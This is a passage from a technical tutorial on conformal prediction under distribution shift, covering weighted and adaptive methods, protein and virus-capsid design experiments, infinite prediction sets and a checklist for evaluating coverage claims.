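On two standard test functions of 20 variables, the conformal sets' coverage on the selected inputs stayed close to the target, and the search made about as much progress as standard methods. The standard methods' own Bayesian intervals had reasonable coverage on randomly held-out data, but their coverage on the selected inputs varied widely, so a check on held-out data would not have revealed the problem. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage theorem doesn't apply to data collected this way.

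Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, supply the missing theorem. Let f be the joint density of all the examples in the order in which they arrived. Given the bag, the probability that example i came last is

(sum of f over all orderings that end with i) / (sum of f over all orderings).

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any joint density f, and the usual proof then gives coverage of at least 1 − α. The probability is hard to compute because the user has to know f and sum it over every ordering.

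Design problems are easier, because the densities of the labels cancel and the engineer knows the probabilities with which each model chose its designs. The order of the n original examples doesn't matter either. At round t, this leaves

(n + 1)(n + 2) … (n + t)

terms. With 32 original proteins and five rounds, that is still about 52 million. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last few rounds. Keeping two reduces the number of terms to 36 × 37 = 1,332, but the guarantee becomes approximate.

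They tested this on the fluorescent proteins, with 32 original proteins, ridge regression and λ = 8. With weights that allowed for only one round of feedback, coverage was below the 90% target in rounds two to four. With weights based on the last two rounds, it stayed above the target in all five rounds. In a split version with a neural network, a coin flip assigned each newly measured design to the training or the calibration data. Weights based on the last three or four rounds kept coverage on target for ten rounds, although some sets were infinite.

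The engineer could also calibrate every round on the original held-out proteins alone. As long as their labels never influence a design, each round is ordinary covariate shift with an exact guarantee. But the designs move further from those proteins with every round, so more of the sets would be infinite.

Prinster and colleagues also tried to prevent infinite sets by capping exp(λμ(x)), or whatever quantity drives the selection, at the highest value for which no input's test share would reach α under one-round weights. Unlike clipping the likelihood ratio, the cap changes which inputs the model may choose, so the weights can still be correct. In active-learning tests on four datasets, the cap removed all the infinite sets over 70 rounds without reducing coverage. The model sometimes improved more slowly at first, but the cap rose as data accumulated, and final accuracy was similar on most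 datasets.

### Certifying candidates before testing them

An engineer deciding which designs to make may need only a lower limit on brightness. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, uses a one-sided score,

(μ(x) − y) / u(x),

which is large when the model overestimates the label. With a weighted threshold of q(x), the lower limit is μ(x) − q(x)u(x), and the method certifies a design if this limit is at least a target value. Choi splits the data and assumes that the design procedure multiplies the original density by a factor proportional to exp(λμ(x)), so the model's own predictions provide the weights.

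The test was a simulation with one input variable and a model that Choi had deliberately made too optimistic. Each of the 40 runs had 300 candidate designs, and α was 0.1.

| Rule for accepting a design | Share accepted | Coverage of the lower limits | Accepted designs below the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction above the target | 100% | – | 59% |
| Unweighted conformal limit above the target | 50% | 41.6% | 22.7% |
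| Weighted conformal limit above the target | 16.7% | 99.0% | 0.4% |

The 41.6% shows how badly unweighted limits can fail when an optimiser selects inputs for which the model's predictions are too high. The 99.0% is weaker evidence for the weighted method. The training inputs lay between −1.5 and 1.5, and all the candidates lay between 1.55 and 3. If the calibration inputs had the same range as the training inputs, the true likelihood ratio was infinite for every candidate. The theorem would then not apply, and an engineer using the correct weights could not certify any candidate. Choi also gave the method the true value of λ, because the estimated value made most of the lower limits useless.

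The guarantee applies to one new candidate at a time, not to the group that passes. With 300 candidates and α = 0.1, about 30 lower limits may be too high. The method certified about 50 candidates per run, and in the worst case all 30 errors could be among those 50. Choi suggests passing the results to a selection procedure by Jin and Candès, which directly controls the share of false certifications.

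## When the relation between inputs and labels also changes

Likelihood-ratio weights depend only on the inputs, so they cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 calibration proteins, and the network's errors on them are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At α = 0.1, the confidence set is the prediction plus or minus about 1.645. The laboratory then buys a new fluorescence reader that reads 1 unit higher for every protein. New proteins still come from the same source, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and weighting changes nothing. The set now contains the label only if a standard normal variable falls between −2.645 and 0.645, so coverage drops from 90% to 73.6%. If the new reader doubled the errors instead of shifting them, coverage would be 58.9%.

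Every test protein has a share of only 1/1,001, so none of the sets is infinite and the engineer gets no warning. A familiar protein gets a short set even if the labels of all such proteins have changed.

A similar failure can happen even with the same reader if brightness depends on something nobody recorded, such as the acidity of the solution. If most calibration measurements used neutral solutions and most later ones use acidic solutions, the same sequence will tend to have a different label. The relation can also change because the network's learned features leave out something relevant, such as the protein position from the earlier example, which never varied in the labelled data.

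Careful data collection doesn't rule out a shift. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. The accuracy of published models fell by 3–15% on one and by more than 11% on the other. Those figures alone don't show whether the shift was in the images or in their relation to the labels.

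### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal the change

If two laboratories have the same calibration data and the same new proteins, but only one has replaced its reader, their data are identical until someone measures a new protein. Any check or correction computed from these data therefore gives the same result in both, although coverage will be 90% in one and 73.6% in the other. Collecting more unlabelled sequences doesn't help. A classifier trained to separate calibration inputs from test inputs can detect a change in the inputs, but replacing the reader changes only the relation between inputs and labels.

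*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) describes the shift in inputs as identifiable and the shift in the relation between inputs and labels as not identifiable. A user therefore has to assume a limit on how much that relation has changed, or obtain some labels.

### Bounding the loss of coverage

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, including the event that the set contains the label. If the weights are correct, coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − d, where d is this distance between the real test distribution and one with the same input distribution but the old relation between inputs and labels.

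For the new reader, d is 0.383, which guarantees coverage of only 51.7%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparing the distributions of the errors is enough, and these can be much closer than the distributions of the full data. The distance between the distributions of the old and new absolute errors is 0.207, so coverage is at least 69.3%, not far below the true 73.6%.

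Their theorem also covers data that drift over time, with no assumption about the joint distribution. The user gives each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1, fixed before seeing the data, and gives the test example a weight of 1. If the examples are independent, coverage falls below 1 − α by at most

2 × (sum of p_i × d_i),

where p_i is the share of calibration example i and d_i is the total-variation distance between its distribution and that of the test example. Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights don't depend on the inputs. They express how far the user trusts each example, usually according to its age.

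Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.001 in total variation from one example to the next, and there are 1,000 calibration examples.

| Weight of an example k steps old | Effective sample size | Largest loss of coverage | Sets at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 points | finite |
| 0.99^k | 199 | 19.8 points | finite |
| 0.95^k | 39 | 3.8 points | finite |
| 0.9^k | 19 | 1.8 points | all infinite |

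In the last row, the calibration weights add up to just under 9, so the test share is just over 10%. Barber and colleagues point out that if all calibration weights were 0, the bound on the loss would be zero and every set would be the whole real line. In their test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long time, while the version with fixed weights stayed close to the target.

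The sets lengthen only if the user raises the nominal level, which has to go up by d to keep 90% coverage. For d = 0.05, the level becomes 95% and the set in the protein example grows from ±1.645 to ±1.96, an increase of 19%. Once d exceeds 0.1, no finite set is long enough for this guarantee. The bound doesn't give the direction of the error. Coverage tends to fall if labels become more variable over time and to rise if they become less variable.

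### Allowing for the worst case within a limit

Cauchois and colleagues construct sets that are valid for every test distribution within a chosen divergence of the calibration distribution. One such divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the new density divided by the old one. The user picks a limit κ (the papers write ρ) and replaces the level 1 − α with the higher level β that solves

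(1 − α) ln( (1 − α)/β ) + α ln( α/(1 − β) ) = κ.

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events, one with probability 1 − α and the other with probability β. Reducing the data to a yes-or-no event can't increase the divergence. So if the set contains the label with probability β under the old distribution, no distribution within divergence κ of the old one can bring that probability below 1 − α. The new level depends only on α, κ and the type of divergence, not on the data or the network. With a finite calibration sample, the guarantee falls short by at most a constant divided by m + 1, and a small further adjustment removes this shortfall.

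The table gives the levels for α = 0.1 and the sets for standard normal errors.

| Limit κ | Raised level | Set | Extra length | Infinite when the test share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | ±1.645 | – | 10% |
| 0.01 | 93.7% | ±1.86 | 13% | 6.3% |
| 0.05 | 96.9% | ±2.15 | 31% | 3.1% |
| 0.16 | 99.2% | ±2.64 | 60% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | ±3.65 | 122% | 0.03% |

The new reader shifts the distribution of labels by a KL divergence of 0.5 and that of the absolute errors by 0.16. A set of ±2.28 would restore 90% coverage, but the robust set is longer because it also protects against worse changes of the same size. At κ = 0.5, finite sets require about 3,800 calibration examples, so all the engineer's sets would be infinite.

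A single limit on the KL divergence of the whole distribution also has to cover any shift in the inputs, because the divergence from the inputs and the divergence from the label relation add up. If the inputs are normal and their mean moves by one standard deviation, they contribute 0.5. Even if the label relation contributes only 0.01, the total of 0.51 again makes every set infinite with 1,000 calibration examples.

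Ai and Ren avoid this by treating the two shifts separately. They use the ordinary likelihood-ratio weights for the input shift and raise the level only to allow for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The divergence of that change must be at most κ at every input. If the likelihood ratio is correct, coverage is then at least 1 − α. In the same example, the level is 93.7% instead of 99.98%, and only about 0.01% of test inputs get infinite sets. With an input shift of two standard deviations, the share of infinite sets rises from 9% to about 13.5%, because a set is now finite only if the test point's share of the weight is below 6.3%.

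Ai and Ren tested their method in a simulation with 50 input variables and a 90% coverage target. The shift moved the means of two inputs by up to 0.8 standard deviations. It also made large errors more common, which changed the relation between inputs and labels by a KL divergence of 0.01. After this change, even a perfectly weighted 90% set would cover only 86.4% of labels. Neither ordinary nor weighted conformal prediction reached the target. The method with one limit for the whole distribution covered well over 90% of labels but often returned infinite intervals. Ai and Ren's method covered almost exactly 90% when κ was 0.01 and stayed reasonably close for κ up to 0.025.

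Three further tests, with a target of 80%, gave the same ranking. One used partly synthetic data on students, with two relevant variables hidden. Another used data on New York to predict incomes in South Dakota, and the third used data from a study to predict willingness to share Covid headlines in its replication. Weighted conformal prediction fell short of the target in all three, though it did better than the unweighted version in the income and headline tests.

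These results depend on the user supplying a suitable κ. Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper limit from a small labelled sample of the test population or, without one, reporting sets for several values of κ. The second option shows how much larger the sets become with more robustness, but doesn't determine how much robustness is needed.

### Adjusting the level as labels arrive

When each label becomes known soon after the prediction, the user can correct the level without assuming any limit on the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working value α_t and update it after every label:

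α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each hit raises the working α by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045. A lower working α gives longer sets.

After the change of reader, the working α has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.022 to restore 90% coverage. If it follows its average path, it reaches 0.05 after roughly 90 labels, when coverage is about 83%. A larger γ would speed this up but make set lengths fluctuate more.

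This method also returns infinite sets, but here the cause is a run of recent misses, so the next input can get the whole real line even if it closely resembles the calibration data. After 23 misses in a row, the working α drops from 0.1 to −0.0035. The threshold would then have to cover more than 100% of the calibration errors, so by convention it is infinite. An infinite set can't miss, so each one raises the working α by 0.0005 until finite sets return. The version in *When World Models Lie* (2026) also sets the threshold to infinity when the working α is exactly zero. If the user keeps the m + 1 correction from split conformal prediction, sets become infinite even earlier, once the working α falls below 1/(m + 1).

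The long-run guarantee depends on these infinite sets. They stop the working α from falling below −γ, and empty sets, which always miss, stop it from rising above 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates up to time T gives

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ × (αT − number of misses).

Since the left-hand side is bounded, the share of misses must approach α as the number of predictions, T, grows. For a starting value of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the share differs from 10% by at most 181/T, which is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, but it no longer follows if the user keeps the working α positive to avoid infinite sets.

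But the guarantee covers the average over a long sequence, so it doesn't limit the chance of a miss on the next input. If every finite set missed its label, the method would eventually return about nine infinite sets for each finite one, and the share of misses would still be 10%. The marginal guarantee of weighted conformal prediction, by contrast, applies to a single new example.

Gibbs and Candès prove a bound for single time steps, under a model in which the data depend on a hidden, slowly changing state. Even if the state never changes and the calibration errors match the test errors perfectly, the bound allows a typical deviation of √(γ/2) from the target, or 5 percentage points at γ = 0.005.

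In practice, the method did well on two problems with a 90% coverage target. When predicting the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a fixed α, coverage moved far from the target for several of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version kept two-year averages close to 90%. When predicting vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone, coverage with a fixed α dropped whenever the time zone changed, but the adaptive version stayed near the target. Coverage for the stocks swung much more widely when the score did not divide the errors by the predicted volatility.

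The update requires a label after every prediction, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels and large batches as open problems. A protein laboratory that measures 200 designs at once cannot update between designs. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) argues that most online methods still adapt slowly and proposes revising earlier steps as new data arrive.

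### What a small labelled sample can do

Suppose the engineer measures 50 new proteins, chosen at random from the test population, with the new reader. If coverage is still 90%, about five sets should miss, and the chance of ten or more misses is only 2.5%. If coverage is 73.6%, that chance is about 88%. Counting misses is less likely to detect smaller drops in coverage. If coverage had fallen to 85%, the chance of ten or more misses would be only about 21%.

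The errors contain more information than the number of misses. The average of 50 errors has a standard error of 0.14, so an offset of 1 unit would be obvious. The engineer could estimate the offset from some of the new proteins, subtract it from later readings, and calibrate on the remaining new proteins.

The 50 proteins can also replace the old calibration data. The threshold is then the 46th smallest of the new errors, and coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%, regardless of how the inputs or their relation to the labels have changed. If the offset were left in place, the set would be about ±2.3. However, coverage varies more between calibration samples, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points compared with 0.9 for 1,000 examples. Coverage is also still marginal, so the sets may miss too often on some kinds of protein.

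Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, address this weakness for classifiers. They train an audit model on half of the labelled test sample to predict whether the old model's answer is correct. They use its output to adjust the old model's probabilities, then calibrate the resulting sets on the other half. Marginal coverage holds for any shift and any audit model, because the calibration half comes from the test population. In their experiments, coverage was substantially higher than with existing methods on inputs where the old model was unreliable. A small sample can be enough because predicting where a model fails is easier than retraining it.

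### Label shift

Unlabelled data can help to correct one kind of change in the relation between inputs and labels, called label shift. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while its appearance on a scan does not change. A given scan is then more likely than before to come from a sick patient, so the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

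The likelihood ratio is now the label's frequency at test divided by its frequency in calibration. The test label is unknown, so the user computes the shares separately for each candidate label, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration patients are sick, matching the rate in their population, but half of the later patients are. Each sick patient then has a weight of 5 and each healthy one 0.556, so the calibration weights total 100. The candidate label "sick" has a test share of 5/105, or 4.8%, and "healthy" has 0.6%, so the two candidates can have different thresholds. A label whose share exceeds α is in every set, whatever the scan looks like, which is the counterpart of an infinite set.

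The user can estimate the new label frequencies by comparing a classifier's outputs on the two populations. If the classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 45% of the later patients, then half of the later patients must be sick. With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. Li, Han and Ma (2026) show in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* that with only 100 labelled calibration examples and 100 unlabelled test inputs, treating the estimated weights as exact can reduce coverage to well below 90%. They compute a region that contains the true weights with high probability and build confidence sets that allow for all the weights in it.

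The estimate assumes that the inputs for each label have not changed. If a new scanner also altered how the disease looks, the classifier might flag a different share of sick patients, and the calculation would give wrong frequencies. For continuous labels such as brightness, *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (2025) develops one method for users with no test labels and another for those with a few. The second method relies mainly on those few labels and uses the older data to make the sets more precise.

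## Reading the sets and acting on the infinite ones

Gene therapies often use the shell of an adeno-associated virus (AAV) to carry genetic material into cells. Most random variants of the shell protein fail to assemble around this material, so engineers want a varied library of sequences that package it well. Fannjiang and colleagues used this problem to test randomised staircase sets on a large scale.

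The data came from Zhu, Brookes and colleagues, who sampled millions of sequences that varied at seven neighbouring positions in the protein (21 nucleotides). Each label was a packaging score, calculated from how common the sequence was before and after a selection experiment. With simulated measurement noise added, the scores ranged from −7.53 to 8.80. Fannjiang and colleagues held out a million of the 8,552,729 labelled sequences and trained a small neural network on the rest.

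They then built a design distribution for each λ from 1 to 7. Each had separate nucleotide probabilities at the 21 sites, chosen to approximate sampling in proportion to exp(λμ(x)). The starting library also had known probabilities at each site, so the likelihood ratio w(x) was a product of 21 known ratios and did not have to be estimated.

Each of 500 trials randomly split the million held-out sequences into 10,000 for calibration and 990,000 candidates. The trial then drew labelled designs from the candidates by rejection sampling and computed a staircase confidence set for each design at α = 0.1.

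Coverage was very close to 90% at every λ. The share of infinite sets stayed near zero up to λ = 4, began to rise at λ = 5, and passed 17% at λ = 7. The average length of the finite sets followed a similar pattern, with little growth up to λ = 4. Predicted packaging kept rising as λ increased, so Fannjiang and colleagues concluded that a λ of 4 or 5 was an acceptable compromise.

### What the 17% measures

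Whether a set can be infinite depends only on the likelihood ratios, so 17% of the sets at λ = 7 would have been infinite even with a perfect network. That share measures how poorly 10,000 calibration sequences represent the designs. Fannjiang and colleagues instead read the infinite sets as a sign that the network could no longer be reasonably certain of its predictions.

With 10,000 calibration sequences, the total calibration weight W is about 10,000, and the set can be infinite once w(x) exceeds about 1,111. A design exceeds that limit if each of its 21 nucleotides is only 1.4 times as likely under the design distribution as in the library, because 1.4²¹ is about 1,170. Using 100,000 of the held-out sequences for calibration would have raised the limit tenfold.

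The share of designs over the limit was higher than the 17% whose staircase sets were infinite. By Li's formula, a staircase set over the limit is infinite with probability 1 − α/p_test(x), which is never above 0.9, so at least 17/0.9, or about 19%, of the designs were over the limit. The ordinary weighted method would have returned the whole real line for all of them.

The results at λ = 7 also rest on few designs. Rejection sampling produced several thousand designs per trial at λ = 1 but sometimes fewer than ten at λ = 7. All 500 trials drew on the same million sequences, and those with the highest ratios were the most likely to be accepted each time. The coverage figure at λ = 7 therefore probably depends on far fewer distinct sequences than one would expect from 500 trials. The experiment also could not detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels, because all the labels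 came from one data set.

Choosing λ by looking at the confidence sets invalidates their guarantee. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, replace this inspection with a formal test. The engineer first sets a success criterion, such as that at least 10% of the designs beat the natural protein. For each λ, the method estimates that share from the predictions and corrects the estimate using the prediction errors on held-out labelled data, weighted by the likelihood ratio. It then computes a p-value for the hypothesis that this λ fails the criterion.

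With seven values of λ and an error rate of 10%, the method accepts a λ only if its p-value is at most 0.1/7, or about 0.014. If the likelihood ratios are known, there is at least a 90% chance that every accepted λ meets the criterion. The method may accept none. This guarantee applies to the population of designs as a whole, so it doesn't provide a confidence set for any single design.

### Coverage among the finite sets

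An infinite set cannot miss, so every miss falls on a finite set. If overall coverage is c and a share r of the sets is infinite, then a share c − r of all sets is both finite and correct. Dividing by the share of finite sets gives

coverage among finite sets = (c − r)/(1 − r).

At λ = 7, with c = 0.90 and r = 0.17, this is 0.73/0.83, or about 88%. The difference is small here but grows quickly with r.

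| Infinite sets | Coverage among finite sets when overall coverage is 90% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 17% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

A method could achieve the result in the last row by returning the whole line for 90% of inputs and the empty set for the rest. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, point out the same effect in classification, where the trivial set contains every class.

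For staircase sets, part of the shortfall comes from the random draws. If the draw for a distant design excludes the outermost band, the design gets a finite set, which may be too short or even empty. Splitting the results by test share p_test(x) instead of by the outcome of the draw keeps these designs separate from familiar ones.

The ordinary weighted method can do better than the table because its overall coverage may exceed 90%, as in the hospital where infants are rare. The guarantee alone ensures only that at most a fraction α/(1 − r) of the finite sets miss the true label.

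### What to report

A report on such sets should give the overall coverage, the coverage among finite sets, the share of sets that are infinite, and the number of labelled test examples. Suppose 34 of 200 designs get infinite sets. The measured coverage among the other 166 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 88% could easily occur when the true coverage is 90%.

The average length is infinite if any set is infinite. Averaging only the finite lengths can mislead, because that average may fall while the sets get worse. Suppose eight designs have sets of length 2 and two have sets of length 8, for an average of 3.2. If a stronger shift makes the two longer sets infinite, the average of the finite lengths drops to 2. The median stays at 2, while the 90th percentile rises from 8 to infinity. Reporting the median and a high percentile is therefore more accurate.

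The distribution of p_test(x) is worth plotting before anyone measures a label. The share of test inputs above 0.1 is the infinite share of the ordinary method at 90% confidence, and the share above 0.05 is the infinite share at 95%. Inputs just below the limit also deserve attention, because the threshold for a finite set is the

(1 − α)/(1 − p_test(x))

quantile of the weighted calibration errors. At α = 0.1, a test share of 0.01 puts the threshold at the 90.9% point, 0.05 puts it at 94.7%, and 0.09 puts it at 98.9%. In the last case, the length of the set depends on the few largest errors in the calibration data, and another sample could give a very different length. The effective sample size adds a rough measure of how much coverage will vary from one calibration sample to another.

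Overall figures can also hide differences between kinds of input. *Beyond Heuristics*, a 2026 paper on predicting the properties of chemicals, warns that a model may cover drug-like compounds too often and environmental contaminants too rarely while its overall coverage looks correct. It recommends diagnostics when coverage within subgroups is critical. For designed proteins, a simple diagnostic is to compute coverage separately in bands of p_test(x). It also helps to count misses above and below the sets separately, because a design procedure favours inputs whose labels the network overestimates. Most misses may therefore be proteins whose labels fall below the lower limit.

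### Why dropping the infinite sets breaks the guarantee

The obvious response to an infinite set is to make no prediction. This is harmless if the report still counts the input and states that the data support no bounded range at this confidence level, because that statement means the same thing as the infinite set.

Dropping the inputs with infinite sets and still describing the rest as 90% sets overstates the coverage of those that remain. When 17% of the sets are infinite, the rest miss about 12% of their labels.

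*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) shows how to correct for this kind of selection when there is no shift. The user decides in advance which sets count as informative, such as those below a certain length or those that exclude ordinary values. The paper's procedure, InfoSP, controls the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported sets that miss the true value.

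1. Build all the sets at level α and keep the informative ones.
2. Multiply α by the share of test inputs kept, and rebuild the kept sets at this stricter level.
3. Drop any set that is no longer informative, and repeat until none drops out.

If 166 of 200 sets are informative at α = 0.1, the next level is 0.083. If 150 are still informative at 0.083, the level becomes 0.075, and if all 150 remain informative there, the user reports them. They are ordinary 92.5% sets, and the expected share of misses among the reported sets is at most 10%.

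InfoSP can be too conservative when few sets are informative. A second version, InfoSCOP, uses part of the calibration data to discard unpromising examples from both the test inputs and the remaining calibration data. If this removes calibration examples with large errors, the final sets can be shorter than the uncorrected ones.

Solomon and colleagues decide in a single step whether to report a set and which one. Their method gives each candidate set a score that rewards it for being small and likely to be correct, then adds a bonus if its coverage is above 1 − α or a penalty if it is below. The method reports the set with the highest score, or nothing if that score is negative. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is 0.1. As the weight on coverage increases, the method first reports the first class alone, then the first two, and finally nothing. The calibration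 data determine how large that weight must be. Patients for whom the method reports nothing might go for further tests.

The proofs for both papers' methods assume that calibration and test examples come from the same distribution, so they don't apply to weighted sets.

### Restricting predictions to a region chosen in advance

Under a known covariate shift, the user can keep the full guarantee by deciding where to predict before looking at the calibration data. Let A be a fixed region of inputs, such as all those with w(x) below some cutoff. For test inputs restricted to A, the likelihood ratio is w(x) divided by the test probability of A inside the region, and 0 outside it. The divisor cancels when the weights are normalized, so the user only has to give calibration examples outside A zero weight and run the ordinary weighted method. Coverage is then at least 1 − α among test inputs in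 A.

In the normal example with a shift of δ = 3, 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, about 47% of the sets are infinite. Under the guarantee, up to 0.1/0.53, or 19%, of the finite sets can miss their labels. If the user predicts only for inputs with a ratio of at most 30, this leaves 36% of the test inputs and a total calibration weight of about 357. An input at the cutoff has the largest test share, 30/387 or 7.8%. This is below α, so all the sets are finite in most calibration samples, and at least 90% of them are correct on average.

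The user now refuses 64% of inputs instead of 47%. Removing the calibration examples with high ratios also removes their weight, so a cutoff at the old limit of 111 would have left some inputs with infinite sets.

In a design problem, the engineer can also lower λ or cap the quantity used for selection, and recompute the weights. This keeps the full guarantee if the calibration labels weren't used to choose the change, but it gives up the designs with the most extreme predictions.

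### Other ways to get a bounded answer

If a label cannot lie outside certain limits, removing the impossible values from its confidence set does not reduce coverage. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest basing these limits on knowledge of the measurement technology. Limits taken from the data are riskier. In the virus experiment, packaging scores ran from −7.53 to 8.80, but a successful design might score higher, and a set cut off at 8.80 would miss it. A set that spans the whole possible range should still count as infinite in the report, because its finite length would make it look informative in a table.

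Lowering the confidence level can make an infinite set bounded. It is safer to fix a few levels in advance, such as 90%, 75% and 50%, and report all of them for every input than to report the highest confidence that gives each input a bounded set, 1 − p_test(x). Each fixed level has its own marginal guarantee. The value 1 − p_test(x) isn't the probability that the particular set is correct. In the hospital with rare infants, for example, an infant can get a bounded set at 9% confidence that extends nearly to the largest adult error. If every infant's error is larger than every adult's, none of these sets contains the true value when the calibration scans are all from adults. The guarantee at 9% doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all patients and all calibration samples.

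**Collecting labels.** Measuring more inputs from the poorly covered region is the only option that adds information about it. For the rare protein family that makes up a quarter of the new designs, the engineer measures nine designs drawn at random, the minimum for a finite threshold at α = 0.1, and uses the largest of their errors as the threshold for the rest of the family. Coverage within the family is then 9/10 on average, although there is a 13% chance that these nine give coverage below 80%. The draw has to be random because the errors of the nine designs with the highest predictions, for example, may not be typical of the others.

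**Adding a modelling assumption.** The engineer can also use a Bayesian or linear-regression interval wherever the conformal set is infinite. If a share r of the sets is infinite and the substitutes miss a share b of their labels, overall coverage can fall by r × b. With 17% infinite sets and substitutes that miss 20% of the time, coverage drops from 90% to 86.6%. Since b is unknown without labels from the region where the sets are infinite, the report should mark which intervals depend on the assumption. Clipping the likelihood ratios also adds an assumption unless the user corrects for the resulting bias.

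### Selective prediction with KMM-CP

When the likelihood ratio is unknown, the user also has to estimate where the two distributions overlap. Laghuvarapu and colleagues do this with a selective version of KMM-CP, their moment-matching method. It gives each calibration input a weight, capped at 30 in the experiments, and each test input a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts both sets of weights together to match the weighted inputs as closely as possible, while keeping the average test weight at or above 0.5. Test inputs that resemble no calibration inputs tend to get weights near 0. The method drops test inputs with weights below 0.2, computes new calibration weights for the rest, and makes predictions only for them.

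The experiments used five collections of 2,033 to 41,132 molecules each. A graph neural network predicted whether a molecule had a certain property, such as toxicity, and the weighting methods used the network's 64 learned features. The test set was the 15% of molecules whose chemical structure was furthest from the average. The table gives average coverage over five runs at a target of 90%.

| Data | Unweighted | Logistic regression weights | KMM-CP | Selective KMM-CP | Molecules kept by selection |
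|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 69.8% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 71% |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 58.6% | 93.1% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 58% |
| BBB-Martins (entry into the brain) | 43.9% | 46.7% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 60% |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 77% |
| HIV (blocking the virus) | 68.4% | 99.7% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 62% |

Selection brought coverage close to the target on four of the five collections. Averaged over targets from 50% to 90%, the selective version had the smallest deviation on all five, and Laghuvarapu and colleagues report a 55% reduction compared with an earlier method for drug data. But on BBB-Martins, the selective version missed almost a third of the labels at the 90% target, even after leaving out 40% of the molecules. A user without test labels would have had no warning of this.

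The comparison also favours the selective version, because it had to cover only the molecules it kept. Running the other methods on those molecules would show how much of the improvement comes from better weights and how much from leaving out difficult cases.

High coverage can also be uninformative when there are only two possible labels. On the HIV data, logistic regression weights gave 99.7% coverage at every target from 50% to 95%. Many of these prediction sets probably contained both labels, which is as uninformative as predicting the whole real line in regression.

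Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove a bound on the coverage error of the basic method. One part of the bound depends on how well the features match. Another part, at 95% confidence, is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. That part is at least 36 percentage points for the BBB-Martins calibration set, which has 305 molecules, and about 8 points for the HIV calibration set, which has 6,169. The bound explains why both a close match and a large effective sample size matter, but it is too loose to certify coverage on data sets of these sizes.

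Selection restores the warning that the basic version lacks, because it gives the user a list of inputs for which the method makes no prediction. Any claim of 90% coverage then applies only to the remaining inputs.

### A checklist for someone else's coverage claim

1. **Population.** Which test inputs does the average cover, and are they the ones that matter for the decision? If the method selected inputs, does the figure refer to all of them or only to those it kept?
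2. **Infinite sets.** What share of the sets is infinite, spans the whole possible range or contains every class? Given this share and the overall coverage, (c − r)/(1 − r) gives the coverage of the rest.
3. **Weights.** Did someone know the likelihood ratios or estimate them? If estimated, from which data, and with what clipping limit?
4. **Independence.** Did the calibration labels influence the model, the score, the choice of test inputs or a setting such as λ?
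5. **Amount of data.** How large is the effective sample size, and how many distinct labelled test examples support the coverage figure?
6. **Stability of the labels.** Do any labels come from the new population, measured in the way that future labels will be?
7. **Randomness.** If the sets are randomised, did the analyst fix the seed before seeing any results?
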